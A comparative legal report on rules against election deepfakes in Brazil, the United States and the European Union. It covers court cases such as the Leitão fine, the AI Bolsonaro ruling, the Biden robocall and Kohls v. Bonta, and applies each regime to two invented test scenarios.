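# Brazil's 2024 election deepfake rules compared with those of the United States, the European Union, India and the Munich tech accord

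## Brazil: the 2024 rules and their use up to the 2026 election

A deepfake is audio, video or an image, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Several governments wrote or adapted rules for deepfakes in elections from 2024 onwards. In February 2024, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE) banned deepfakes in election campaigning, required labels on other AI-made campaign material and made online platforms liable for leaving violations up. In the United States, a federal regulator applied an existing law to AI-voiced phone calls, and individual states passed deepfake laws. The European Union put transparency duties into its AI Act, India relied on advisories, and a group of technology companies signed a voluntary accord in Munich.

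The TSE runs elections, writes binding rules for them and judges the disputes that follow, jobs that many countries keep separate. Congress had passed no law on AI when the court acted. At a hearing of the Senado Federal, Brazil's upper house, in June 2026, one speaker traced the court's rule-making power to the electoral code and the statutes on elections and parties. The speaker described the rules as an attempt to fill gaps in legislation and said they provoke deep debate about how far electoral judges should intervene. Under the elections statute, Law 9.504 of 1997, the TSE must issue its instructions by 5 March of each election year, so it can revise its AI rules every two years whether or not Congress has acted.

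This report compares how the regimes treat the same two invented examples. The *endorsement video* is a realistic AI video in which an absent politician backs a candidate. The campaign posts it two days before the vote, with a label and the politician's consent. The *stay-home recording* is an unlabelled clip in a candidate's cloned voice telling supporters not to vote.

### The label rule and the ban

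The rules are part of the TSE's standing resolution on electoral propaganda, the Brazilian legal term for campaign advertising in any medium, paid or unpaid. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732*, dated 27 February 2024, added the articles on AI.

Article 9-B requires anyone responsible for propaganda that uses AI to create, replace, omit, merge or overlay images or sounds, or to change their speed, to state prominently that the content is fabricated or manipulated and to name the technology. Audio must open with the notice. A still image needs a visible label and a mention in its audio description, video needs both the opening notice and the label, and printed matter needs a notice on every page or face where the AI content appears. The rule does not cover touch-ups of picture or sound quality, logos and similar graphics, or customary campaign devices such as a montage that puts a candidate and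 a supporter in one photograph.

Under the same article, a campaign may use chatbots and avatars to talk to voters if it discloses their use, but they may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. If a campaign breaks the disclosure or chatbot rules, the platform must remove the content immediately, on its own initiative or on a judge's order.

The opening clause of Article 9-C prohibits fabricated or manipulated content that spreads notoriously untrue or decontextualised facts and could damage the balance of the race or the integrity of the process. Paragraph 1 does not require a false fact. It forbids anyone to help or harm a candidacy with synthetic audio or video that invents, swaps or changes a person's likeness or voice. The person may be living, dead or fictional, and the ban applies "even with authorisation". Neither consent nor a label is a defence.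 This definition is wider than the everyday one because it includes a video of an invented voter praising a candidate, even though no real person's likeness is used. It is also narrower because it covers only audio and video, so a still image falls under the label rule unless it spreads a falsehood.

Paragraph 2 classes a breach as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, for which a candidate loses the registration or, after the election, the mandate. It also refers to the electoral code's offence of spreading false facts in campaigns. That offence carries two months to a year of detention or a fine of 120 to 150 daily units, and the offender must have known the fact was false, according to *Atualização em Direito Eleitoral com foco nas Eleições de 2026*, training slides by the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso (TRE-MT). Article 9-H also allows a civil fine of R$5,000 to R$30,000,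 under article 57-D of Law 9.504, even after the content has been removed.

Under article 9-E, platforms, which the resolution calls application providers, share civil and administrative liability if they fail to take down certain risky content immediately during the electoral period. This content includes anti-democratic acts, hate speech, falsehoods about voting and counting, and AI content that breaches the labelling rules. Article 9-D adds a general duty of care that applies even without notice from a court.

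### From the 2024 municipal elections to the TSE

The clearest test of the ban came from the 2024 mayoral race in Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará. The candidate Evandro Leitão posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to say they were "Closed with Leitão", meaning that they backed him. A trial judge fined him R$15,000, but the regional court reversed the fine because it did not believe the clip could help or harm the candidacy. On 8 May 2026, the TSE ruled unanimously in *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026) that the fine should stand.

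Leitão had argued that the video was an obvious joke with crude editing, and that a deepfake must at least look plausible. Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, who wrote the decision, answered that the prohibition has an "objective nature", so once a campaign fabricates such content for electoral purposes, nobody needs to prove that it could mislead a voter. He cited two single-judge decisions from 2025 in support. Justice André Mendonça had upheld a fine over a fake endorsement by Donald Trump in São Paulo state, and Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques had upheld a ruling against a manipulated Instagram video in Pernambuco.

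The fine in Fortaleza was half the legal maximum, and its amount was settled about nineteen months after the election, which Leitão won. The complaint was an ordinary one against irregular propaganda, which leads to a fine. To take away a mandate, an opponent has to bring a separate action for abuse of power. It is unclear whether anyone has lost a registration or mandate under paragraph 2. The TSE decisions described here ended in fines and content removals, but regional courts decided many other cases. In a dissertation at the University of Brasília, Azevedo analysed 101 of their rulings from the 2024 elections, examining who was targeted and on what grounds judges found a deepfake. She concludes that deepfakes aimed at women candidates amount to gender-based political violence.

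Collections of rulings like hers include only cases that reached court. They cannot measure deterrence, because there is no case file for a deepfake that a campaign decided not to make or for one that nobody complained about.

### What the court added for 2026

On 2 March 2026 the TSE's justices unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which amends the same standing text. Its most conspicuous addition is a blackout from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it ends. During that period, nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new AI-made or AI-altered content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labelled. Justice Kassio Nunes Marques, who drafted the resolution and later became the court's president, said the aim was to keep unwanted surprises out of the most critical days.

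The blackout is broader than the deepfake ban because it applies even if the content doesn't help or harm anyone, and it also covers still images. But it protects only candidates and public figures, and it applies only to new material, so it is unclear whether a campaign can leave online a labelled picture that it posted a week earlier.

A candidate who complains that a recording is fake may be unable to prove it. Under the new article 9-I, a judge who gives reasons has discretion to shift the burden of proof to the accused when technical difficulty would make proof excessively onerous for the complainant. The accused must then show how and at which stages of production AI was used, and that the information is true.

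The amendment closed a gap in platform liability under article 9-E. The 2024 wording covered AI content that breached the labelling rules, but did not clearly cover a properly labelled deepfake. The 2026 wording adds any content the resolution prohibits. Once platforms know that a court has ordered content removed, they must also take down identical or substantially equivalent copies without waiting for a new order. Platforms that sell political promotion must give advertisers a field for declaring AI use. All platforms must draw up compliance plans with measures for each duty, measurable indicators and deadlines.

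Article 28 now also covers AI assistants. Providers may not let their systems rank, recommend or prioritise candidates, or express an electoral preference, even when the user asks. This rule addresses a different concern from deepfakes, since a chatbot can tell a voter whom to choose without impersonating anybody. Providers also may not let their systems generate sexual imagery of a candidate, or campaign advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

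The propaganda rules do not apply to messages that an individual sends consensually, in private or in a restricted group. In a decision of 18 June 2026, the TSE (2026) similarly held that a message in a private group is not in itself negative electoral propaganda. The exemption is large because much political talk in Brazil happens on WhatsApp.

### The AI Bolsonaro case

The hardest case of the 2026 campaign arose on 25 July, before the campaign formally began, at the national convention where the Liberal Party (PL) made Senator Flávio Bolsonaro its presidential candidate. His father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, had been sentenced to 27 years for leading a coup attempt. He was under house arrest, Correio Braziliense (2026) reported, and could not attend. An AI-generated version of him appeared instead and, according to AP's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes*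 (2026), urged the audience "to open arms" for his son. The event was also streamed live on social media.

A federation of three left-wing parties, including President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's Workers' Party, asked the TSE to act urgently, arguing that the video was both premature campaigning and a forbidden deepfake. Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026) reported that within days two senior judges, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court and Nunes Marques, disagreed in public.

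While that request was pending, the court was already handling AI videos aimed at Flávio Bolsonaro himself. On 14 August the TSE (2026) unanimously confirmed part of an injunction against a realistic, unlabelled video. The judgment distinguishes criticism, which expresses a value judgment or a rhetorical association, from claims that someone did something specific and checkable, which need some basis in reality. On 25 August, Mendonça ordered another video removed and proposed that a deepfake must have a degree of realism "objectively capable of producing a false perception of authenticity", as quoted in Agência Brasil's *Mendonça propõe tese para julgamento sobre deep fake no TSE* (2026). According to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes* (2026), the coming ruling could affect more than 50 pending cases, over material such as simulated endorsements and invented polls.

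On 1 September, the court ruled 4–3 in Flávio Bolsonaro's favour. Nunes Marques wrote for the majority, joined by Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira. Cueva, Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha dissented. The justices also adopted a general definition of a deepfake. Estadão Conteúdo's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026) lists the criteria: the content must be synthetic, be realistic enough to confuse a voter, and create or alter the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. The definition excludes quality adjustments, logos, and stylised avatars, drawings and caricatures without a lifelike appearance. The ban applies only to electoral propaganda.

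Press accounts differ on the votes behind these points. AP reports a 5–2 vote on the definition, whereas Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) reports that vote on the limit to electoral propaganda, with Cueva and Azevedo Marques in the minority. Estadão Conteúdo reports that the same two justices dissented on the general thesis. Most likely, the same majority of five carried both the definition and the limit, but the accounts do not confirm this.

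They also explain differently why the video escaped the rules. AP describes a private event before the official announcement of the candidacy, and Estadão Conteúdo an act before the formal start of the campaign. Either way, the majority did not regard the video as electoral propaganda. None of the three outlets reports a finding that the digital Bolsonaro was too crude to deceive.

The judges disagreed mainly about the live stream. For the three dissenters, a video that might be lawful inside a party convention became unlawful when it went out on social media. The majority held, again by 4–3, that streaming a convention does not automatically turn an expression of support into premature propaganda. Meio News reports that judges must consider the content, language, intended audience and context. This leaves parties some leeway, since a clip of a convention speech nominally addressed to party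 members can reach the same voters as an advertisement.

Limiting the deepfake ban to propaganda is also hard to reconcile with article 3-C of the TSE's own 2024 resolution, which extends the label rule and the ban, so far as they apply, to political content published outside the campaign period. If the ban now covers only propaganda, article 3-C has much less effect before a campaign starts.

The court also changed direction on realism. In May it had rejected Leitão's argument that a crude fake is not a deepfake. In September it made realism part of the definition, and three justices in the new majority had joined the unanimous Fortaleza judgment. That judgment did not require proof of even the *potential* to mislead, whereas Estadão Conteúdo's summary of the new test refers to that potential. This makes it harder to reconcile the two decisions by treating realism as a property of the video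 that requires no proof of an effect on actual voters. Cueva, who had written the May decision, stood by it, arguing that synthetic content meant to help or harm a candidacy is enough, however lifelike it looks.

There was good reason to want a narrower definition. Three specialists in electoral law, Coura, Liz and Gomes, had complained in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the resolution treats similar situations inconsistently. Generative AI can now produce from scratch what deepfake tools once made by altering an existing video, so the same clip could fall under both article 9-B, which permits it with a label, and article 9-C, which forbids it even with one. The September ruling helps judges decide which article applies. A cartoon candidate needs a label, while a lifelike one in an advertisement is illegal. But the ruling does not draw a clear line between a caricature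 and a convincing replica, so each judge has to decide when a video only needs a label and when it could lead to loss of mandate.

### The two test items in Brazil

Article 9-C forbids the endorsement video at any point in the campaign, despite the label and the politician's consent, because it realistically recreates a living person to benefit a candidacy. Shown two days before the vote, it also falls within the 72-hour blackout. A platform that leaves it up shares liability. The campaign risks a fine, and the candidate could in principle lose their registration or mandate. If the party had shown the same video at its July convention, the September ruling would probably have protected it.

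The stay-home recording is illegal as well. It clones a candidate's voice to harm that candidate and carries no label, and if it appears in the last three days before the vote, it also breaks the blackout. It would be hard for a defendant to argue that telling people to stay at home is not electoral propaganda, because the message is designed to take votes from a candidate. If the cloned candidate cannot prove the recording is fake, the judge may shift the burden of proof to whoever published it.

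Platforms must immediately remove a deepfake clip posted on a public profile. But the propaganda rules don't cover a clip that one person forwards to another in a private WhatsApp group, so they give a candidate no claim against the person who forwarded it.

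## United States: the FCC robocall ruling and the state deepfake laws

The United States has no counterpart to Brazil's national rules. It has only a federal ruling on telephone calls and differing state laws, some of which judges have struck down. Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* (September 2026) found no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states.

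### A cloned voice in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The message said that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans and that voters should save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services, described how he did it in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024).

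Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. An acquaintance turned it into audio with ElevenLabs software for $150. Kramer sent the recording to a calling firm with a list of likely Democratic voters. He told the firm to make the calls appear to come from the mobile phone of a former state party chair, who was helping to run a campaign for Biden in the primary. The firm placed 9,581 calls before 7:15 that evening. Confused recipients rang the number back, and the former chair, who had known nothing about the calls, started correcting the message.

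Kramer admitted responsibility a month later, after the acquaintance went to the press. He had done other work for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals, but said Phillips's campaign knew nothing about the calls. He compared himself to someone who slips through airport security to expose its flaws.

### What the FCC ruling covers

The FCC responded by applying an existing law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). The act prohibits calls to home lines that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's prior express consent, according to Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024). It has a similar rule for mobile phones, and both rules have exceptions, such as emergencies. On 8 February 2024, the FCC unanimously ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial", so callers who use one need the recipient's consent.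 Telemarketers need that consent in writing, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). The ruling applies even when a live operator controls the AI voice during the call.

According to lawyers in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), robocalls with AI-generated voices remain legal, subject to the same restrictions as other recorded calls. A campaign can still use a cloned voice to phone people who have agreed to receive such calls. The lawyers were correcting the impression given by the FCC's (2024) news release the day before, which announced that the agency had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal.

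The ruling requires consent from the listener, not from the person whose voice is cloned, and it applies whether or not the message is deceptive. It covers only telephone calls, so it does not apply to a deepfake video on a social network or a cloned voice in a television advertisement. It also does not apply to a human impressionist who phones voters live. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) points out that the ruling does not require consent for using AI to write text.

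Later in 2024 the FCC proposed a rule requiring political advertisements on radio and television to disclose their use of AI. The rule would have filled part of the gap, but Shapanka's account indicates that no such rule was in place by September 2026.

### The penalties and the trial

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids displaying a misleading number with intent to defraud or cause harm. It did not base the fine on the AI ruling, which came eighteen days after his calls. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The imitation of Biden's voice helped to prove Kramer's intent, but the offence was displaying a false number, so this law would not have applied if he had displayed his own.

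The penalty for Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls onto the network, also concerned caller ID. The FCC had proposed a $2 million fine for failing to follow its rules on authenticating callers' numbers. In August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters agrees* (2024), and the settlement required it to check its customers more thoroughly.

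New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, under state laws that did not depend on AI. He faced eleven felony charges of voter suppression, each with a maximum of seven years in prison, and eleven charges of impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every charge, even though he admitted creating the calls (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). His lawyers argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. Kramer has said he will not pay the FCC's fine (CBS News, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

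### California's three statutes

Most state laws on election deepfakes are either disclosure laws, which let campaigns use AI if they tell the audience, or prohibitions, which ban certain deceptive deepfakes, often only for a set period before the vote. In September 2024, California adopted one law of each kind and a third that put duties on platforms.

The disclosure law, AB 2355, requires candidates and political committees to state when they have used AI to create or substantially alter an advertisement. It does not apply to ordinary users. It stayed in force when a judge blocked the prohibition, as the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) reported.

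The prohibition, AB 2839, applied for 120 days before an election. It covered "materially deceptive" content, meaning digitally created or altered audio or visual media that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. The law banned distributing such content if it showed a candidate or elected official doing or saying something they had not, and was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that could falsely undermine confidence in the result. Candidates could publish deepfakes of themselves, and anyone could publish satire, but only with a prescribed disclaimer. Anyone who received prohibited content could sue whoever had posted or reposted it.

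AB 2655 used almost the same definition but applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. They had to:

- provide an easy way for residents to report deceptive election content, and answer each report within 36 hours;
- remove a reported deepfake within 72 hours if it was likely to harm a candidate, or to falsely undermine confidence in an election;
- remove identical or substantially similar copies of anything they had already taken down;
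- label some other deceptive content, including material posted before the 120-day removal period began.

The removal and labelling duties applied only if the platform knew that the content met the legal test or recklessly ignored that fact. Candidates, officials and public prosecutors could ask a court to order compliance, but the statute did not provide for damages. It exempted satire and parody without defining either. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) identifies a lopsided incentive in the statute, which allowed suits against platforms for removing too little but not for removing too much.

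Applying the law would have been a large task for X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which carries about 170 billion posts a year. Its reviewers would have had to know who was standing for office, when each election took place, and whether the person shown had really said the words. In an analysis, a committee of the California legislature had warned that this information could be "arcane" for minor contests.

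### *Kohls v. Bonta*

The lawsuit against these laws began with a video posted in July 2024 by Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan. It imitated a campaign advertisement, with an AI version of Vice President Kamala Harris calling herself a "deep state puppet", and had the word "parody" in its title. Elon Musk, who owns X, reposted the video, and it drew more than 100 million views, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that such a video should be illegal and promised to sign a bill to make it so.

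California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2655 and AB 2839 on 17 September 2024, and Christopher Kohls sued the same day. The satirical website The Babylon Bee, the lawyer Kelly Chang Rickert, X and the video platform Rumble later sued as well, and the court combined the cases. The defendants were California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and its secretary of state, Shirley Weber. Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked AB 2839 on 2 October, fifteen days after it took effect and before the November election. He ruled against both laws in August 2025, on different grounds.

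#### Platforms and Section 230

The outcome of the case against AB 2655 depended on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. This federal law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post, and it overrides state laws that conflict with it.

California accepted that X and Rumble were online services and that the posts came from other people, so the only dispute was whether AB 2655 treated the platforms as publishers. Mendez held that it did, because removing content is something publishers do and adding a label is similar to editing. He struck down the reporting duty too, because it served the removal and labeling duties. He also found that it conflicted with a separate clause of Section 230, which protects services that give users tools for restricting objectionable material. He did not decide whether AB 2655 violated freedom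 of speech.

On appeal, California argues that the law leaves platforms no editorial choice and so does not treat them as publishers. It adds that platforms need only respond to reports, not monitor their sites, and that their duty is simply to obey a statute. X Corp. replies that forcing a platform to remove users' posts is what Section 230 prevents, and that the duty to find copies does require monitoring. It also argues that if a general duty to obey the law were enough to escape Section 230, no statute could conflict with it. This last argument seems hard to answer. The appeals court has also applied Section 230 where a platform could avoid liability only by removing what users had posted.

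If the ruling stands, states could not punish platforms, as Brazil does, for leaving deepfakes online, however narrowly their laws define the term. Congress would have to change Section 230 to allow such penalties.

#### Speakers and the First Amendment

AB 2839 was aimed mainly at people who post deepfakes, so the main question was whether it violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled that it did.

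California argued that the law covered only fakes that passed as authentic records, and that these resembled defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. Mendez rejected the comparison because AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely, not that someone had relied on the lie or suffered an injury, as fraud does. It also let almost anyone who had seen the clip sue, while defamation law gives that right to the injured person. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects even some deliberate lies, so an intention to deceive voters did not by itself remove that protection.

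He also found that the law favoured one side of an argument, because it punished deepfakes that harmed a candidate but not those that made a candidate look better. For these reasons, he applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires the state to show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it.

California passed the first part of the test because Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections, citing the New Hampshire robocall. But he found that the state had not shown why less restrictive measures would fail. Public figures could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy, and others could correct a false video. California's expert warned that political deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, and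 Mendez found that California had not proved such tools inadequate. Corrections are least likely to help when a deepfake is released just before a vote.

The exception for satire did not save the law either. California said Kohls's work was parody and so did not pass for an authentic record, but it had earlier argued that a voter could have mistaken the Harris video for a real one. The exception also required satirists to add a notice that could fill the screen. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and held that requiring one was itself a restriction on speech. He also found the law too vague, and struck it down in full.

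This reasoning could also put disclosure laws at risk. California had compared its disclaimer to campaign-finance disclosures, which courts review less strictly, but Mendez rejected the comparison for satirists. AB 2355 has a better chance of surviving because it binds candidates and committees, as campaign-finance law does, but the court did not decide that question in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

Mendez also suggested that a narrower law could target false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also let only candidates who were harmed sue.

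### The appeal and the other states

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 19 September 2025. It filed its opening brief in January 2026, and its opponents answered on 11 March. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a timeline kept by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, shows no decision or other entry since then. The briefs address only AB 2655, and it is unclear whether California has separately appealed the ruling on AB 2839.

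In the meantime, California has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 covers, including those that did not sue. The order on AB 2839 protects the plaintiffs, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. A private person could still sue someone other than the plaintiffs under AB 2839 in state court, which would not have to follow Mendez's decision. But the defendant could cite that detailed ruling, so the suit would probably fail.

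Minnesota's law, passed in 2023, is older and has lasted longer. It bans people from spreading AI-generated deepfakes meant to influence an election. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it in September 2024. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, refused to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for an injunction, which undercut her claim of urgency. Because the ruling was based on that delay, it gives other states little reason to think a similar ban would survive a full challenge.

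Judges elsewhere have ruled on the free-speech question and sided with the challengers. In January 2026, in another case brought by The Babylon Bee, a federal judge struck down Hawaii's 2024 ban on "materially deceptive media", finding that it discriminated by content and speaker, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Montana's law, passed in 2025, prohibits AI content meant to deceive voters in the 60 days before an election. KTVQ reported in *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) that the dispute involved campaign material showing three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Judge Susan Watters found a First Amendment violation in September 2026 and ruled for a political committee accused of breaking the law. Unlike the Harris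 video, the Montana material came from an ordinary election fight, so the constitutional problem extends beyond comedy.

### The two test items in the United States

The endorsement video was probably legal in California even before the court rulings. AB 2839 prohibited deepfakes likely to harm a candidate, and this one is meant to help. An opponent could argue that helping one candidate harms another, but Mendez read the law as not covering favourable portrayals. AB 2655 would at most have required the platform to add its own label. Since the rulings, the campaign's main duty has been to disclose its use of AI under AB 2355, which the existing label should satisfy if it follows the required form. That duty applies whether or not the politician consented. If the campaign sent the soundtrack as a robocall, it would need the recipients' prior consent unless an exemption applied.

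Before the rulings, AB 2839 would have prohibited posting the stay-home recording online in the 120 days before an election. Any recipient could have sued, and AB 2655 would have required a large platform to remove the recording once somebody reported it. But the platform would have had up to 72 hours to do so, so if it received a report two days before the vote, it could have complied after the polls closed.

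Since the rulings, neither law has offered a dependable way to remove the recording. The impersonated candidate may be able to sue the person who made it for defamation or invasion of privacy, but a judgment would almost certainly come too late. A rival campaign that used the recording in an advertisement without the required disclosure would violate AB 2355, but that law does not apply to an anonymous user. A large platform can decide under its own rules whether to remove the recording.

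Sending the same recording by telephone is illegal nationwide unless the recipients have agreed to such calls or an exemption applies. A false caller ID could bring a second federal penalty. A criminal conviction is less certain, since the New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer over a very similar message.

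## European Union: the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is a general rule about AI-made content. Its official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, does not mention candidates or voters, and the same duties apply to commercial advertisements and party broadcasts. It requires disclosure but does not ban deepfakes. A labelled deepfake can still be unlawful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) note that data protection law, criminal law and people's rights over their own image and voice still apply. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

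### Who is responsible

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company that sells its own voice-cloning software is a provider, and a political party that uses the software to make an advertisement is a deployer.

A campaign may be able to avoid being a deployer by hiring someone else. Under the guidelines, a company is not a deployer if it orders an advertisement from an agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI. If regulators treat parties the same way, only the agency would have to label the result. If a volunteer makes a deepfake on the party's behalf, however, the party has the duty to label it.

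The Act exempts individuals who use AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity". One example in the guidelines is a person who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. A supporter with no role in a campaign can therefore post an unlabelled deepfake of a candidate without breaching Article 50. The exemption does not cover people who regularly earn money from the activity.

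Platforms that only host other people's content are neither providers nor deployers. The guidelines encourage them to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require it.

### Marks, labels and written text

Paragraph 2 requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that AI made them. The duty applies whether or not the content is deceptive. It does not cover standard editing, such as correcting grammar, or changes that leave the user's material substantially the same.

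Paragraph 4 requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, things, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A realistic picture of a riot at a polling station can therefore be a deepfake even if it shows nobody recognisable. Under the guidelines, "existing" includes anything that could plausibly exist, so an invented voter counts, as under Brazil's rules. The deployer does not have to intend to deceive. It can be enough that the content would mislead children, elderly people or others who know little about AI, if the deployer could foresee that they would see it.

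People must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special software when they first encounter the deepfake. A deployer therefore cannot rely on the provider's machine-readable mark.

The duty is lighter for work that is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not hamper people's enjoyment of the work. This partly answers Judge Mendez's objection that California's compulsory disclaimer would ruin a joke. The lighter duty covers satire only if the audience can recognise it as such, and if a clip is also informative, the ordinary duty applies.

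AI-written text needs a disclosure when someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics. No disclosure is needed if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least check the facts. A party that drafts a policy paper with AI, checks it and publishes it under its own name should not need a label, but a website that posts AI-written election news without reviewing it would.

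### Fines, dates and the code of practice

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, would normally handle a complaint that a party had left off a required label. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers whose systems run on their own general-purpose models. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies. Article 50 sets no deadline for dealing with a deepfake before a vote.

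Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date set in the original Act. The Commission had proposed delaying the marking duty until 2 February 2027, but Parliament and the Council agreed on a shorter delay, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. The resulting amendments, known as the digital omnibus, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendments gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August. Newer systems had to comply immediately, and deployers got no extra time. Nobody has to add labels to deepfakes made before 2 August.

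The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, sets out the practical details. The Commission published the final version on 10 June. It judged the code adequate on 8 July, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed that assessment the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies that follow the code have a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, while others must do so by other means.

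The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed by 18 November. The 103 signatories of the providers' section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. ElevenLabs, whose software cloned Biden's voice for the New Hampshire robocall, is not among them, although Article 50 applies to any provider that offers its system in the EU. The 219 signatories of the deployers' section include many advertising agencies and news sites, but none is recognisably a political party.

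### What EU election law adds

Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to carry a label that identifies them as political and names the sponsor, whereas Article 50 requires disclosure that AI made the content. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. One measure it suggests is marking realistic fakes prominently, whether or not AI made them. The AI Act also imposes stricter duties for systems meant to influence how people vote, which it classes as high-risk. SCL reports that the omnibus postponed the rules for several high-risk areas until 2 December 2027, and the same date most likely applies to these systems.

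### The fake withdrawal of Catherine Connolly

Ireland elected a president on Friday 24 October 2025. Earlier that week, a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted a fake bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. An AI version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that the independent candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. An AI version of Connolly then confirmed it, and an imitation of RTÉ's political correspondent said the election was cancelled and Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would automatically become president, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'*. Like the stay-home recording, the video gave a candidate's supporters a false reason not to vote.

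The video was online for almost 12 hours. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reported that Meta removed the account on the Wednesday, after the Irish Independent contacted the company. The Irish Examiner says Meta acted after the Electoral Commission raised concerns. Osborne's *Deepfake AI video 'disgraceful attempt to mislead voters', Connolly says* gives the video almost 30,000 views. The Irish Post gives nearly 200,000, possibly because it counted several videos, and adds that earlier fakes from the same account had stayed up for days. RTÉ reported that fake bulletins also appeared on YouTube.

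Connolly won the election. The following month, Art O'Leary, chief executive of the Electoral Commission, told a parliamentary committee that his office had caught the video "within minutes" and that "the system worked with Meta", RTÉ reported. If both his account and the 12-hour figure are right, most of the delay came after officials noticed the video.

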